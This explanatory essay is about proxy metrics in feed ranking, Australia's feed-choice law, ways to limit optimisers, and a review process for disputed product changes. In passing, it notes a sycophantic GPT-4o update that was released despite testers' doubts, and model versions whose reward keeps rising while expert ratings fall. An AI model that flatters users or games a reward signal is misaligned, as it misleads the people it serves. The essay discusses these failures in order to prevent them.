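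Australia will soon require platforms to notify new and existing users and let them choose whether their default feed includes personalised recommendations or shows the friends and creators they follow. The Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026) set out the plan in September. The communications minister, Anika Wells, said that turning the algorithm off would not be the default, according to Rintoul's *Social media laws*, although some coverage called the plan a switch to chronological defaults. GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026) points out that the plan does not specify how platforms order posts in the "following" feed. A platform might therefore still rank those posts by predicted engagement.

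Parliament passed the law, the Digital Duty of Care Act, on 25 November 2026, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives. It takes effect after 12 months. The government is still consulting on the rules for which services must offer the choice and how the controls will work. The maximum fine for breaching the law's wider duty to prevent harm is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026).

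Nobody yet knows how many people will change their feeds. The European Union has required large platforms to offer an opt-out since 2023, but analysts told The Straits Times (*Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*) that platforms found ways around the rule, such as making the option hard to find. A notification that asks everyone to choose should avoid some of this. Meta's figures on hidden likes suggest that a chronological default would change more people's feeds than an optional setting, but that default would also make the choice for people who never thought about it.

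If platforms sent the notification to randomly chosen users a few months before everyone else, researchers could test the law by measuring the effect of offering the choice of a "following" feed. Comparing people who choose that feed with people who don't would be a poor test, because the two groups probably differed beforehand.

### Limit the optimiser

Some losses come from things nobody has thought to measure, so adding signals can't prevent them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study ways to limit the optimiser instead.

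One repair is to restrict side effects. If the optimiser can't change any attribute the proxy omits, and the proxy correctly values the attributes it includes, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. But designers would have to protect attributes they may not have identified. Researchers have tried penalising large changes to the state of the world, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

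Another repair is to update the proxy as conditions change. At each step, designers include the attributes where a small increase would add the most utility for the resources it uses. This guarantees an improvement only near the current state, so designers must update the proxy before the system has moved far. The optimiser must also use any resources it frees by cutting attributes the proxy omits. A company that revises its metric once a year while its ranking model learns every hour is unlikely to meet these requirements.

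Combining the two methods can lead to the best possible state. At each step, the system gives up some of the attribute where more would help least to increase the one where more would help most, and holds the others constant. In the four-attribute example, this means lowering the highest attribute to raise the lowest. If the service starts with revenue at 2, engagement quality and diversity both at 4, and well-being at 8, the system first trades some well-being for revenue.

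| Attributes the system can change | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 18.0 |
| Revenue and well-being | 5.83 | 4 | 4 | 5.83 | 19.7 |
| Engagement quality and well-being | 5.83 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 19.8 |
| Revenue and diversity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20.0 |

The service reaches the maximum of 20 in three steps, even though each proxy contains only two attributes. But the first proxy includes well-being, which the designers found extremely hard to measure. They also need to know roughly how all four attributes compare before they can choose a pair. The method therefore reduces how much they must measure at once, but it can't replace regularly checking everything that matters.

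A real service can approximate these limits with simple rules. The news app could require a person to approve any change that cuts a category's places by more than 10% in a month. In the invented example where match reports fell to under 1% of places, this rule would have required a person's approval after the second weekly update, when match reports had lost 18% of their places. The editor could then have checked the click rate, seen that it was steady, and fixed the error.

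Developers can also stop training early. They save several versions of a model during training and ask experts to rate answers from each one. If four successive versions get rewards of 60, 70, 78 and 82 but expert ratings of 6.0, 7.1, 6.9 and 6.2, the second version is probably the best to release. The experts should confirm the choice by rating fresh answers. Stopping early gives up any real improvements in later versions that the ratings missed.

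### Let objections block a release

OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts, because its other results looked good. A company can decide beforehand what to do when testers have doubts but the other results look good.

A useful rule is to have reviewers put each objection in writing, with an example, the people the change could harm, and a test result that would change the reviewer's mind. A serious objection then blocks the release until someone has run that test. The person who decides what happens next shouldn't earn a bonus from the metric, and must give written reasons for overruling an objection. The test needs a deadline, because otherwise one reluctant reviewer could delay a good change indefinitely.

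Reviewers make mistakes too. They are few, may share the same tastes, and sometimes dislike a design only because it is new. The company should record which objections later proved correct, including those it overruled. If it releases a random half of the disputed, low-risk changes and delays the rest, it can learn whether the objections predict real problems.

Australia's law will require platforms to consider some of these risks before a release. They must submit risk assessments at least once a year and notify regulators before significant changes that could create new risks of harm, according to *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions* (Goel, 2026). A written record of objections would help a regulator judge whether a company took a known risk seriously.

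### A decision with conflicting evidence

Suppose the news app tests a new style of story summary that ends on a cliffhanger. For two weeks, it shows the new summaries to 100,000 readers and the old ones to another 100,000. In each group, 4,000 readers answer a survey. Before the test, the owners wrote that they wouldn't accept a fall of more than 2 percentage points in the share of readers who found a story worth their time.

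| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Clicks | Up 2%, clearly more than chance |
| Readers who found the story worth their time | Down from 60% to 58.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.4 to +1.0 points |
| Five reviewers | Three object that the new summaries hide the main fact |

The survey can't rule out a loss greater than the owners' limit. A team that looks only for statistical significance would still release the change, because clicks rose significantly and the survey score didn't fall significantly. But the extra clicks may not be a benefit, since some readers may have opened stories only to learn what the old summaries would have told them.

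One option is a larger survey. To detect a fall of 1.2 points reliably, the app would need about 27,000 answers in each group, nearly seven times as many as it has. At the same response rate, that means sending the survey to about 670,000 readers per group.

A much smaller test can check the reviewers' objections. If the new summaries hide the main fact, readers should notice, so the app can ask, "Did the summary tell you what the story was about?" About 300 answers in each group would be enough to detect a fall in yes answers from 80% to 70%. Suppose the app collects 500 from each, and 81% say yes to the old summaries but only 68% to the new ones. The difference is 13 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 18, which supports the reviewers' objections.

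One reviewer cited a flood warning that showed the affected streets only after the reader opened the story. The app should remove cliffhangers from warnings at once, without waiting for a survey, because the harm could be serious and the fix takes almost no work.

For other stories, the team rewrites the summaries to state the main fact first and tests them again. Clicks are now 0.8% higher than with the original style, and 80% of readers say the summary told them what the story was about. The team also surveys readers on whether stories were worth their time. If the results now rule out a loss of more than 2 points, the team can release this version to 95% of readers and keep 5% on the old one for six months. If the confidence interval is still too wide to rule out that loss, the owners have to decide whether a 0.8% gain in clicks justifies the remaining risk, and they should record their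 reasons.

If just as many readers had understood the new summaries, the team would have had less reason to trust the objection, though that result still wouldn't have shown that readers valued the stories as much. A larger survey or a limited release with a holdback would then have been reasonable.

### New measures become targets too

A survey score is no longer an independent check once it enters the ranking formula or decides a team's bonus. Creators might end their videos by asking viewers to rate them as worth watching, and product teams might send the survey when people are in a good mood. A model that predicts survey answers partly from clicks can also bring back some of the bias towards clicks that the survey was meant to correct.

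The auditor should therefore keep at least one measure out of the formula, the launch rules and people's pay. This could be a survey with a different question or an expert review of a random sample. If the optimised survey score rises while the independent measure falls, the survey score has probably stopped being a good guide. The company must not make the independent measure a routine target, but it has to act on it sometimes, or there is no point in collecting it.

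Adding measures also means deciding how to weight them, such as how many clicks a point on the survey is worth. A company might try to find the weights that produce the highest retention, but Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to do it. Experiments need to be large and long, so companies can test only a few combinations. Estimates from past behaviour are more precise, but differences between users bias them. Even with perfect estimates, the company would still be assuming that retention is the right goal.

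### Who chooses the values

People can reasonably disagree about what a feed should promote, and even a neutral-sounding question can favour one answer. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask users whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If they are right, the company chose a question that supported its existing standard, while users appeared to be setting that standard themselves.

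Letting each user decide works best when the choice, such as seeing more sport or getting fewer notifications, affects mainly that user. It works less well when other people bear the harm. A reader may enjoy a false rumour about a neighbour, but the neighbour has no setting that stops it from being shown, so someone other than the reader has to set a limit.

Both companies and governments can misuse that power. *Value Alignment* acknowledges that a platform or government could use value-based ranking to impose its values on a population. In Australia, the US ambassador and the opposition argue that the new law will lead platforms to censor lawful speech, while the government says the law makes companies responsible for preventing foreseeable harm.

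A company can make its choices easier to challenge by publishing what its ranking rewards, who chose the weights, and which groups did worse in its tests. Publishing the exact weights makes the ranking easier to game, so the company may prefer to give them only to independent auditors. It should also consult people who don't use the service but are affected by it, such as the councillors, neighbours and competitors in the news app's stories, because surveys of the app's readers won't include them.
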